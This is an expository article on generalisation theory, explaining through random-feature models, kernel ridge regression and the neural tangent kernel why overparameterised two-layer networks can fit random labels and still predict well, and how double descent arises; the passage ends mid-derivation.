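# Random-feature and kernel explanations of random-label fitting and double descent in two-layer neural networks

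## Two-layer networks, kernels and test error: the basic ideas

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function reproduces a set of examples, such as photographs paired with labels naming what they show. Many networks have more weights than training examples. Such a network can usually reproduce its examples exactly, even when the labels are random. When trained on the true labels, it often does well on new photographs too. Classical statistics gave little reason to expect that a model able to fit random labels would also do well on new data.

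Random-feature models and kernel models are simplified networks in which this combination can be studied by calculation. Their output is a linear function of the trained weights, so the result of training has an exact formula. To follow the calculations, a reader mostly needs linear regression and a few definitions from statistics.

### The network and its errors

A two-layer network takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and returns a single number:

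f(x) = α [ a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x) ]

Each of the N terms is a hidden unit. Unit j computes the inner product w_j·x, applies a fixed nonlinear activation function σ (often σ(z) = max(0, z)), and multiplies the result by an output weight a_j. The factor α only sets the overall scale. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) uses the same formula but numbers the units with i.

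Ordinary training changes both layers, so it fits N(d + 1) weights, d for each vector w_j and one for each a_j. A random-feature model keeps the w_j at their random starting values and trains only the N output weights. With 784-pixel images and 1,000 hidden units, ordinary training fits 785,000 weights and the random-feature model fits 1,000. The random-feature model's output is still nonlinear in x, but it is linear in the a_j, so fitting them is ordinary linear regression. When the w_j are trained too, the error is a non-convex function of the weights, and in general we cannot write down an exact formula for the trained network.

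The training data are n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n), where y_i is the label of input x_i. With squared loss, the two errors are

training error = (1/n) Σᵢ (y_i − f(x_i))²

test error = E (y_new − f(x_new))²

where E is the average over a fresh pair from the same source as the training data. No predictor has a lower test error than f*(x), the average label of inputs equal to x. Whatever error f* leaves is noise in the labels. The excess test error of any other f is E (f(x) − f*(x))², its mean squared distance from f*.

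A model is overparameterised when it has more trained parameters than training examples, and it interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, so that its training error is zero. The two tend to occur together because an exact fit requires solving n equations, one per example, and a system with more unknowns than equations usually has many solutions. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, says that overparameterisation makes interpolation possible and also leaves room to choose the right interpolating model. But having more weights than examples does not guarantee a solution. Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that if the output depends on only k of the weights, with k smaller than n, an exact fit may not exist, however many other weights the model has.

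### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Suppose an experimenter keeps the training inputs, draws the noisy labels again and retrains, many times over. The fitted function f̂ comes out a little different each time. Let f̄ be its average over these repetitions. The excess test error then splits into two parts:

average excess test error = E (f*(x) − f̄(x))² + E (f̂(x) − f̄(x))²

The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging out the noise. The second is the variance, the amount by which the noise in a given set of labels changes the prediction.

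The nearest-neighbour rule shows the trade-off between the two. It predicts, for a new input, the label of the closest training input. It interpolates, since each training input is its own closest neighbour. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, test it on labels of +1 or −1 that come from coin flips. The best prediction is 0 everywhere, with a mean squared test error of 1. The nearest-neighbour rule is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its error is 2. Averaging the k nearest labels instead reduces the error to 1 + 1/k, but the rule no longer fits its training data exactly. When the labels do follow a pattern, a large k also increases the bias, because the average includes distant examples whose labels differ because of that pattern.

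Textbooks draw this trade-off as a U-shaped curve of test error, which Hardt and Recht (2021) reproduce in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. As a model grows more complex, its training error keeps falling, while its test error falls to a minimum and then rises. The model underfits to the left of the minimum, where it is too rigid to follow the pattern, and overfits to the right, where variance dominates. An interpolating model would sit far to the right. According to Bartlett and colleagues, most classical texts include the rule that a model fitting noisy data too closely will predict badly. The rule became so familiar that many people now use "overfitting" to mean both the close fit and the bad predictions.

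### Why the ability to fit anything looked like a defect

We cannot infer from an exact fit alone how well a model will perform on new inputs. Hardt and Recht show this with a linear model that has more weights than training and test examples combined. For any random labels assigned to the test inputs, some setting of the weights reproduces both those labels and every training label. With those weights, the model has zero training error but predicts the true test labels no better than guessing.

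Statisticians made the worry precise with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Take n inputs and flip a fair coin for each, writing εᵢ = +1 or −1. Search the whole class for the function g whose values agree best with the flips, record the score |(1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ g(xᵢ)|, and average the score over many rounds of flipping:

R_n = E sup_g | (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ g(xᵢ) |

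For functions that take only the values +1 and −1, a class containing one function scores close to 0 when n is large, because that function agrees with about half of the flips. A class that can match every pattern of flips scores 1.

The score controls the gap between training and test error. For quantities between 0 and 1, a theorem that Bartlett and colleagues review puts the expected largest gap in the class between R_n/2 − √(log 2 / 2n) and 2R_n. For a classifier, the quantity is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. If the classifiers can match every pattern, these values have a complexity of about 1/2, so the expected largest gap lies between roughly 1/4 and 1. The upper limit adds no information because an error rate never exceeds 1, but the lower limit implies that some classifier in the class performs very differently on new data than on the training data.

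An older measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, leads to the same conclusion. It is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible labelling. For neural networks it grows at least about as fast as the number of weights, so guarantees based on it need many more examples than weights. Van Erven (2026) notes in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7* that in practice the weights usually far outnumber the examples, and calls this mismatch a "first glimpse of a mystery".

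The pessimistic argument has a gap, because the theorem concerns the worst function in the class, and training returns one particular function that may be far from the worst. An obvious repair, which does help, is to measure a smaller class, such as the networks whose weights stay below a certain size. For two-layer networks with a bounded, smoothly varying activation function, Bartlett and colleagues quote a bound that depends on the size of the weights but not on the number of hidden units.

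With noisy labels, even the repaired bounds fail for an interpolating model. Suppose the noise has variance τ², and we keep the training inputs but draw fresh labels for them. At each input the model still predicts the old label, whose mean squared difference from f*(xᵢ) is τ², so the excess error on the relabelled inputs is τ² however large n is. Bounds of this type hold for any input distribution, so they must cover this case and can never drop below τ². An explanation of harmless interpolation must therefore use facts about the inputs, in particular that new inputs differ from the training inputs.

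### Least squares, ridge regression and the minimum-norm interpolator

Suppose a fixed function φ maps each input x to a vector φ(x) of p numbers, called its features, and the model predicts b·φ(x), where b is a vector of p trained weights. In a random-feature model, the features are the outputs of the N hidden units, up to scale, so p = N. The feature vectors of the n training examples form the rows of an n × p matrix Φ, and their labels form a vector y.

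Least squares picks the b that minimises ‖y − Φb‖², the sum of squared training errors. When p is at most n and the columns of Φ are linearly independent, the answer is unique:

b̂ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy

When p exceeds n, the matrix ΦᵀΦ has no inverse and infinitely many b achieve the same minimum. Ridge regression restores a unique answer by adding a penalty of strength λ > 0 on the squared size of the weights, so that it minimises ‖y − Φb‖² + λ‖b‖². Its solution has two equivalent forms:

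b̂(λ) = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

They agree because (ΦᵀΦ + λI)Φᵀ and Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI) are the same matrix. The left form requires solving p equations and the right form only n, which is the cheaper route for an overparameterised model. (Some authors divide the sum of squares by n, which rescales λ by the same factor.)

Now let λ shrink to zero. If the rows of Φ are linearly independent, the right-hand form tends to

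b̂ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y

This is the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest of all weight vectors that fit the labels exactly. Any other interpolator can be written as b̂ + v. Both fit the data, so Φv = 0 and v is perpendicular to every training feature vector. Since b̂ is a linear combination of those feature vectors, v is also perpendicular to b̂, and Pythagoras gives ‖b̂ + v‖² = ‖b̂‖² + ‖v‖².

Take a model with two weights and one training example, which has features (1, 2) and label 5. Every weight vector b on the line b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fits the example exactly. Here ΦΦᵀ = 1² + 2² = 5, so the formula gives b̂ = (1, 2) × 5/5 = (1, 2). The table compares b̂ with three other exact fits and shows what each predicts for a new input with features (2, 1).

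| Weights b | Squared length | Prediction for features (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), minimum norm | 5 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 10 | 7 |
| (5, 0) | 25 | 10 |
| (−5, 5) | 50 | −5 |

All four have zero training error, but their predictions range from −5 to 10. In an overparameterised model, the choice among interpolators determines the predictions on new inputs.

Ordinary training leads to that choice automatically. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. For squared loss, each step is a linear combination of the training feature vectors. Starting from b = 0, the weights in the example can move only along the direction (1, 2), and they reach the line of exact fits at the point (1, 2). Bartlett and colleagues state the general result that gradient descent started from zero on an overparameterised linear model converges to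 the minimum-norm interpolator, for any step size at which it converges. From another starting point, it converges to the interpolator closest to that point. Researchers call this effect implicit regularisation because the training method tends towards small weights even though the objective contains no penalty on their size.

Bias and variance also have exact formulas here. Let the labels be y = Φb* + noise, with true weights b* and independent noise of variance τ², and write S = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹. Substituting into the ridge solution gives

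b̂(λ) − b* = −λSb* + SΦᵀ(noise)

The first term produces the bias and the second the variance. In the small example, take b* = (1, 2) and the new input (2, 1), where the correct answer is 4. As λ approaches zero, the bias vanishes and the variance approaches 0.64τ². With λ = 5, the average prediction drops to 2, so the squared bias is 4, but the variance falls to 0.16τ². This penalty therefore lowers the expected squared error when τ² exceeds about 8.3. An interpolator can also be biased. If b* were (3, 1), the correct answer would be 7, but the minimum-norm prediction would still average 4, because the one training example gives no information about the component of b* perpendicular to (1, 2).

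### Kernels

A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their feature vectors:

K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′)

Let K_n be the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs, and k(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. Then K_n is just ΦΦᵀ, and k(x) is Φφ(x). Putting the right-hand form of the ridge solution into the prediction b̂·φ(x) gives

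f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ y

The features have disappeared from the formula, and only their inner products remain.

Kernel ridge regression reaches the same expression by starting from a kernel. It looks for a function of the form c₁K(x, x₁) + … + c_nK(x, x_n), a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The coefficients minimise ‖y − K_n c‖² + λcᵀK_n c, and the solution is c = (K_n + λI)⁻¹y, so the predictions are identical to those of ridge regression on the features. The representer theorem shows that restricting the search to such sums does not exclude the best function. Any part of b perpendicular to all the training feature vectors would increase the penalty without changing the fit, so the best b has no such part.

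In the example, the kernel value of the training input with itself is 5, and with the new input it is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The kernel formula with λ = 0 gives 4 × 5/5 = 4, the same as before. An input with features (2, −1) has kernel value 0 with the training example, so the model predicts 0 for it whatever the training label is.

With a kernel, nobody has to write the features down. The kernel (1 + x·x′)² corresponds to a feature list containing every product of at most two input coordinates, up to constant factors. For 784 pixels that list has 308,505 entries, but computing one kernel value takes only one inner product of two vectors of length 784. The list may even be infinite, which is how a kernel can stand in for a network with infinitely many hidden units. A kernel also defines the size, or norm, of a function f as the length of the shortest weight vector b that produces it. The minimum-norm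 interpolator is the smallest function, in this sense, that passes through all the training labels.

### The two questions

With λ = 0, the kernel coefficients are K_n⁻¹y. If K_n is invertible, the model fits any list of labels exactly, even coin flips. This raises two questions. The first is how a two-layer network comes to have an invertible kernel matrix, and so to fit pure noise. The second is why, when real labels contain some noise, fitting all of it along with the pattern does not ruin an interpolating model's predictions on new inputs.

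## The experiments that raised the question: random labels and double descent

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on the true labels and then on random labels, and found that the networks could fit both. Researchers at Ohio State University later found that kernel machines can also fit random labels, and with a colleague at Columbia they measured how test error changes as a model grows.

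### Networks trained on random labels

Most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. After cropping, each colour image consisted of d = 2,352 numbers. Two of the networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks that apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The others were fully connected, with no structure specific to images. One of these had a single hidden layer of N = 512 units and about 24 weights per training image. It was a two-layer network in the sense used here, except that it had ten outputs, one per class.

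The team trained every network by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. They used the same training settings for true and random labels, and turned off all explicit regularisation (anything added to training to discourage overfitting). With the true labels, every network reached 100% training accuracy. The table shows how those networks did on the test images and what happened with random labels.

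| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Test accuracy after training on random labels is necessarily about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. Surprisingly, the networks memorised almost all of the 50,000 random training labels, and this took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones.

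The team then scrambled the images instead of the labels. In one test they rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random order, and in another they used a different random order for each image. In a third they replaced the images with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The networks fitted the training data in all three cases. Fitting began sooner with noise images than with random labels on real images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than natural images of the same class, which would make it easier to give them different labels.

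Experiments with intermediate amounts of label noise replaced each label with a random class with probability p. Training error was zero at every p. Test error rose steadily with p, reaching 90% at p = 1, the same as random guessing. At moderate noise levels, the networks therefore memorised the wrong labels and still learned the pattern in the correct ones, though with some loss of accuracy.

The largest test used ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A full-size network, Inception V3, reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy on random labels. The team had not adjusted the training settings for random labels and thought that some adjustment would probably have raised training accuracy to 100%.

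### What the random labels rule out

The small Inception network's training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. Both runs used the same architecture, number of weights, training method and images. A complexity measure that depends only on these has the same value in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference.

This argument applies to VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs, which is nearly what the experiment tests, and the results suggest that it is close to its maximum of 1 for these networks. Uniform stability measures how much a training method's output can change when one training example changes. As Zhang and colleagues define it, uniform stability does not depend on the labels.

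*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random-label results count against the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could represent. If the reachable functions formed a simple class, training error would have to be close to test error. A network is bound to fail on new random labels, so it would also fail on its training labels. But it fits them, so the functions that gradient descent can reach must be numerous enough to memorise the data.

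Some bounds depend on the trained function, for instance on its margin, the distance by which it separates the classes. The margin can differ between true and random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the random-label results do not yet exclude such bounds. They also point out that the classical theorems remain true. A simple class guarantees a small gap for every source of data, but a complex class may still do well on the data at hand.

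On this data set, only the convolutional networks both fitted the training images exactly and predicted well. The two-layer network also fitted all of its training images, but it classified only about half of the test images correctly, which is five times the rate for guessing.

### Training with and without regularisation

Zhang and colleagues tested whether explicit regularisation explains the good predictions, using three common kinds. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights, as ridge regression does. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. The results below are for Inception V3 with the true ImageNet labels.

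| Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| Data augmentation only | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| Weight decay only | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| None | 99.53% | 59.80% |

Without any regularisation, the network still classified 59.80% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Regularisation had a smaller effect on CIFAR-10. Random cropping and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, while weight decay made almost no difference to the two-layer network (50.39% with it and 50.51% without). In most cases, regularisation also failed to prevent memorisation. Inception V3 with both weight decay and dropout still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. The small AlexNet was an exception and could not fit random labels when trained with weight decay.

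Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for a small gap between training and test error. The CIFAR-10 results support this well. The claim that regularisation is unnecessary needs qualifying for ImageNet, where regularisation raised test accuracy by 18 percentage points and the most accurate network misclassified about 8% of its training images. These results show that a network can fit nearly all its training data and still classify many test images correctly, but they don't establish that fitting all of it leaves test accuracy unharmed.

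### Kernel machines behave in the same way

Zhang and colleagues also solved the kernel equations with λ = 0, using a kernel that depends on the distance between two images' pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 46%, slightly lower than the 49.5% for their two-layer network with both layers trained. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the test error was 1.2%, and a ridge penalty did not reduce it.

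Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, studied such interpolating kernel machines systematically. They used two kernels, where σ is a width chosen for each data set:

Gaussian: K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

Laplacian: K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖ / σ)

The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels both give a similarity of 1 for identical inputs and less as the inputs move apart. The Gaussian is smooth, whereas the Laplacian has a sharp point at distance zero, somewhat like the kink in the activation function max(0, z).

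The experiments compared exact kernel interpolators with the same models at several points during gradient training, on six data sets of images, speech and text. Stopping early should help if interpolation is harmful, but it helped only slightly. The gain was below one percentage point in every case except the Gaussian kernel on a collection of newsgroup messages, where it was 2.6 points. On MNIST, the interpolators had test errors of 1.24% (Gaussian) and 1.57% (Laplacian).

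Both kernels could also fit random labels, but the Gaussian kernel needed many more epochs (passes through the training data) to do so. On MNIST, the Laplacian kernel took 4 epochs to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones, while the Gaussian kernel took 20 and 873. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the Laplacian kernel took 8 epochs for the true labels and 21 for random ones. The two kernels had similar test errors with true labels, so how fast a model fits noise is a poor guide to how well it predicts.

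The experiments with label noise bear on the second question, why fitting noise need not ruin the predictions. Belkin, Ma and Mandal replaced 10% of the MNIST labels with random classes. A random class is wrong nine times in ten, so even a perfect classifier disagrees with 9% of the noisy test labels. A classifier with error e on clean labels has error 0.09 + 0.9e on noisy ones. The table uses this formula to show how much the noise in the *training* labels worsened the predictions for n = 15,000, with the nearest-neighbour rule for comparison. All three methods fit every noisy training label.

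| Method | Error, all labels clean | Error on noisy test labels if trained on clean ones (calculated) | Error on noisy test labels after training on noisy ones | Damage from fitting the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 2.07% | 10.9% | 12.16% | 1.3 points |
| Laplacian kernel | 2.39% | 11.2% | 11.41% | 0.3 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.60% | 13.1% | 21.21% | 8.1 points |

When a training image has a wrong label, the nearest-neighbour rule gives that label to every new image that lies closest to that training image. The kernel machines also reproduce the wrong label on the training image itself, but it hardly affects their predictions for other images. Even with 80% of the labels corrupted, the kernel machines predicted well above chance.

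Belkin, Ma and Mandal also prove a theorem that poses a problem for generalization bounds based on the norm of the fitted function. If the labels are noisy, any function from a Gaussian kernel that fits them with some margin must, with high probability, have a norm greater than A exp(B n^(1/d)), where A and B are positive constants. This is because functions of norm at most R can match arbitrary labels on only about (log R)^d points, and fitting the noise requires matching them on a number of points proportional to n. Most of the available bounds contain a power of the norm divided by a power of n, so they grow without limit as n increases. For images, however, the theorem is weak at realistic sample sizes. With d = 784, raising n from 1 to 60,000 only raises n^(1/d) from 1 to 1.014. The measured norms are better evidence. In an artificial data set with two well-separated classes, 1% label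 noise increased the norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed at about 1%.

### The case for studying kernels first

Belkin, Ma and Mandal argue from these results that theorists are unlikely to understand deep networks until they understand kernel machines. A kernel machine is equivalent to a two-layer network, possibly infinitely wide, with a fixed first layer. It can fit random labels, and it predicts well after fitting noisy ones. This behaviour therefore requires neither depth nor training the first layer.

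An interpolating kernel machine fits its training data exactly, which counts against the explanation that training gives up some accuracy on that data in return for a simpler function. The choice of loss function also seems an unlikely explanation, because gradient descent started from zero takes a kernel machine to the same interpolator for any strictly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). The remaining explanation is a preference for a small norm among all the functions that fit the data. For kernels, the minimum-norm function has an exact formula, but the existing bounds still did not explain why it predicts well, so it makes sense to solve this case before attempting a harder one.

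The argument's weak point is that two methods can behave alike for different reasons. The nearest-neighbour rule also interpolates and often predicts reasonably well, without minimising a norm over any set of weights. A deep network might predict well mainly because it learns features, which a kernel machine cannot do. Results on CIFAR-10 give some evidence of this, since the kernel machines had test errors of 49% and 52% and the small Inception network had 14%. The comparison is loose because the kernel machines used only greyscale images, but colour is unlikely to account for such a large gap. Belkin, Ma and Mandal conjecture a similar preference only for fully connected networks, and they acknowledge that deep networks have no known counterpart of the representer theorem.

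This argument is a good reason to start with kernels, but it does not guarantee that the explanation will carry over to neural networks. It is most persuasive for fully connected two-layer networks, whose test error on CIFAR-10 was close to that of a kernel machine.

### Test error as the model grows

None of these experiments followed a single type of model from too small to fit the data to much larger than necessary. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, did this first with random Fourier features, a random-feature model of the form

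f(x) = a₁ exp(i w₁·x) + … + a_N exp(i w_N·x)

Here i is the square root of −1, so each feature combines a cosine and a sine wave over the input space. The vectors w_j come from a normal distribution. When N exceeds n, the method uses the minimum-norm interpolator. As N goes to infinity, the model approaches a kernel machine with the Gaussian kernel.

The training set was n = 10,000 MNIST images. For N well below 10,000, the test error fell and then rose as N increased, following the textbook U. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the number of unknowns for each class equals the number of examples and the model first fits the training data exactly. There the classifier was wrong about 90% of the time, no better than guessing among ten digits. As N increased further, the test error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U. The infinite-width kernel machine did better than the model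 at any finite N. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named this pattern double descent.

The same shape appeared with 10,000 training examples from each of four other data sets, covering photographs, speech and text. Features of the form max(0, w·x) gave similar curves on MNIST and SVHN, although the SVHN runs needed a ridge penalty (λ = 4 × 10⁻⁶) to keep the calculation numerically stable near the peak.

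The norm of the weight vector also peaked at N = n and then fell. In a one-dimensional illustration, they fitted ten points with 40 random features and then with 4,000. The norm, rescaled for the number of features, dropped from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve looked much smoother. They propose that a larger model predicts better because it contains smoother functions that fit the same data.

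Peaks of this kind in minimum-norm regression were already known. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), Vallet and colleagues demonstrated one on artificial data in 1989, and Opper and colleagues proved in 1990 that in certain settings the error falls as soon as one moves away from the peak. Duin published similar curves for real data in 2000, with the number of features on the horizontal axis.

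Belkin, Hsu and colleagues went beyond this early work by finding double descent in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and in two-layer networks with both layers trained. They trained the networks on 4,000 MNIST images with ten outputs, one per digit, so an exact fit means matching 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 numbers. A network with N hidden units has 785N + 10(N + 1) weights, including constant terms, so it reaches 40,000 weights at about N = 50. Test error peaked near this size. As with random features, it followed a U-shaped curve below the threshold and fell again above it.

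This curve is weaker evidence than the one for random features, because the training procedure changed at the threshold. Below the threshold, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, so that training error would fall steadily with size, and training stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. Above the threshold, each network started from random weights and trained for a fixed 6,000 epochs. The team repeated the MNIST experiment with random starting weights at every size. The results varied much more from run to run, but the double descent was still visible.

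Belkin, Hsu and colleagues give several reasons why people had rarely noticed the second fall in test error in neural networks. The peak covers a narrow range of sizes, so an experimenter who tries only a few widths can miss it. Regularisation and the common practice of stopping training when the test error stops improving both flatten the peak.

They also use the same count of weights to estimate where larger networks fall on the curve. ImageNet has about a million examples and a thousand classes, so an exact fit might need around a billion weights. Many ImageNet networks have fewer, so on this estimate they are still on the U-shaped part of the curve. Inception V3 also has far fewer than a billion weights, yet in Zhang and colleagues' experiment it classified 99.53% of the ImageNet training images correctly. The results are compatible because the estimate is for matching all thousand outputs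 exactly for every image, whereas a correct classification only requires the right output to be the largest. The location of the interpolation threshold therefore depends on what counts as fitting the data, as well as on the number of weights.

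## Approximating a two-layer network by a linear model

Least squares gives an exact formula for a random-feature model, but not for a two-layer network with both layers trained. To calculate how such a network behaves, theorists replace it with a model that is linear in the trained weights. They can either freeze the first layer at random values and train only the output weights, or train both layers and assume that the weights move so little that a first-order expansion around their starting values stays accurate.

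### Freezing the first layer

Draw the vectors w₁, …, w_N at random, keep them fixed, and set the output scale to α = 1/√N. The features of an input x are then σ(w_j·x)/√N, one per hidden unit, and the kernel is

K_RF(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_j σ(w_j·x) σ(w_j·x′)

This is an average of N independent random terms. For any fixed pair of inputs, the law of large numbers therefore takes it to the expected value of σ(w·x)σ(w·x′) as N grows. When σ(z) = max(0, z) and the entries of each w_j are independent standard normal numbers, the limit has an exact formula, which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give in a slightly more general form:

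K_RF(x, x′) → ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ [ sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ] / 2π

Here θ is the angle between x and x′. For two identical inputs of length 1, the limiting kernel value is 0.5. A single hidden unit's contribution then has a standard deviation of about 1.12, so K_RF typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.035 with 1,000 units and by about 0.0035 with 100,000.

Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, proposed random features to save computing time. Kernel methods work with an n × n table for n training examples, and training on half a million examples could take days. Their main features were sine and cosine waves with random frequencies, which Belkin, Hsu and colleagues also used later. For these features the kernel is an average of N cosines, and for a given pair of inputs, the probability that it differs from its limit by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−Nε²/2). With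 N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 1.3%.

In one of their tests, with 32,000 examples, ridge regression on 500 random frequencies took 9 seconds and had a test error of 14.9%, compared with 7 minutes and 15.1% for an exact kernel classifier. On a larger data set about forest cover, however, even 5,000 frequencies were far too few to match the exact method, giving an error of 11.6% compared with 2.2%.

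The n × n matrix of K_RF values has rank at most N, so it has no inverse when N is less than n, even if every entry is close to its limiting value. A kernel machine with the limiting kernel may therefore fit labels that the finite random-feature model cannot.

### Expanding the network in all its weights

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied networks in which every layer trains. For a two-layer network, let w_j and a_j now denote the starting weights, and let u_j and c_j be the changes that training makes to them. By the chain rule, the derivative of a_jσ(w_j·x) with respect to w_j is a_jσ′(w_j·x)x, and its derivative with respect to a_j is σ(w_j·x). To first order, the network is therefore

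f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + α Σ_j a_j σ′(w_j·x) (u_j·x) + α Σ_j c_j σ(w_j·x)

where f₀ is the function that the network computes before training. The right-hand side is the neural tangent model. It is linear in the changes u_j and c_j, although it is still nonlinear in x.

The features for the first layer form N blocks of d numbers each. If every a_j is +1 or −1, its sign can be absorbed into u_j, and the block for unit j is σ′(w_j·x)x, up to scale. With σ(z) = max(0, z), the derivative is 1 when w_j·x is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the block is either a copy of the input or all zeros. Each hidden unit therefore adds an adjustable linear function on one side of the boundary w_j·x = 0. Training also moves this boundary in the real network, but the tangent model keeps it fixed at its initial position.

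The inner product of two feature vectors gives the neural tangent kernel. For α = 1/√N and a_j = ±1 it is

K_NT(x, x′) = (x·x′) (1/N) Σ_j σ′(w_j·x) σ′(w_j·x′) + K_RF(x, x′)

The first term comes from training the first layer and the second from training the output weights. For max(0, z), the average in the first term is the fraction of hidden units that are active on both inputs, which tends to (π − θ)/2π. The table gives the limits of both terms for inputs of length 1 and normally distributed w_j.

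| Angle between inputs | First-layer term | Output-weight term (K_RF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 0.304 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.159 |
| 120° | −0.083 | 0.054 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 |

The random-feature model has N trained weights and the tangent model has Nd + N, as many as the network. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, leave out the N output weights because they are a small share of the total. Their inputs have length √d and their w_j have length 1, which also makes the first-layer term of the kernel about d times as large as the output-layer term.

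To fit arbitrary labels exactly, each model must be wide enough to have at least one trained weight per training example. For 10,000 MNIST images and a single output, the random-feature model needs at least 10,000 hidden units and the tangent model at least 13.

### How the training error shrinks

The same calculation can train both models. The vector b holds the trained quantities, which are the output weights in the random-feature model and the changes u_j and c_j in the tangent model. It starts at zero in both. The predictions on the n training inputs are f₀ + Φb, where f₀ now stands for the list of starting predictions (all zero in the random-feature model). The remaining errors, or residuals, are r = f₀ + Φb − y.

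Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On the loss ½‖r‖², it changes b at the rate

db/dt = −Φᵀr

Since r changes only through Φb, multiplying by Φ gives

dr/dt = −ΦΦᵀr = −K_n r

where K_n is the table of kernel values between training inputs. The trained weights have dropped out, and the kernel alone determines how the errors evolve.

The matrix K_n is symmetric, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors v_i of length 1, with eigenvalues κ_i that are never negative. Along each eigenvector the equation reduces to simple exponential decay:

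r(t) = Σ_i exp(−κ_i t) (v_i·r(0)) v_i

Suppose there are two training inputs, each with kernel value 1 with itself and 0.8 with the other. The eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2. If the model's outputs start at zero, the residual for labels (1, 1) falls to 1% of its initial size by t = 2.6. For labels (1, −1), this takes until t = 23, because the model has to give very different outputs to similar inputs. Random labels often differ between similar inputs, which would help explain why the kernel machines of Belkin, Ma and Mandal took longer to fit random labels than true ones.

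Jacot and colleagues measured these rates on 512 MNIST digits, using a network 10,000 units wide to approximate the limiting kernel. They used the mean squared error, which divides every eigenvalue by n. The three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the corresponding parts of the residual take about 22, 930 and 1,280 units of time to fall to 37% of their starting size.

They also tested the prediction on real networks by choosing targets for which the whole initial residual lay along the second eigenvector. In theory, the network's function should then move to the target in a straight line. Of the networks tested, which were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units wide, the wider ones followed this line more closely. The narrower networks learned faster than the theory predicts, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

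### Where training ends

If K_n is invertible, all its eigenvalues are positive and every residual decays to zero. If an eigenvalue is zero, the part of the residual along the corresponding eigenvector never changes. Conditions that keep the smallest eigenvalue above zero are therefore central to fitting random labels.

Integrating the equation for b shows which of the many exact fits training selects. Let the starting predictions be zero, so that r(0) = −y and r(t) = −exp(−K_n t)y. Then

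b(t) = Φᵀ K_n⁻¹ [ I − exp(−K_n t) ] y → Φᵀ K_n⁻¹ y

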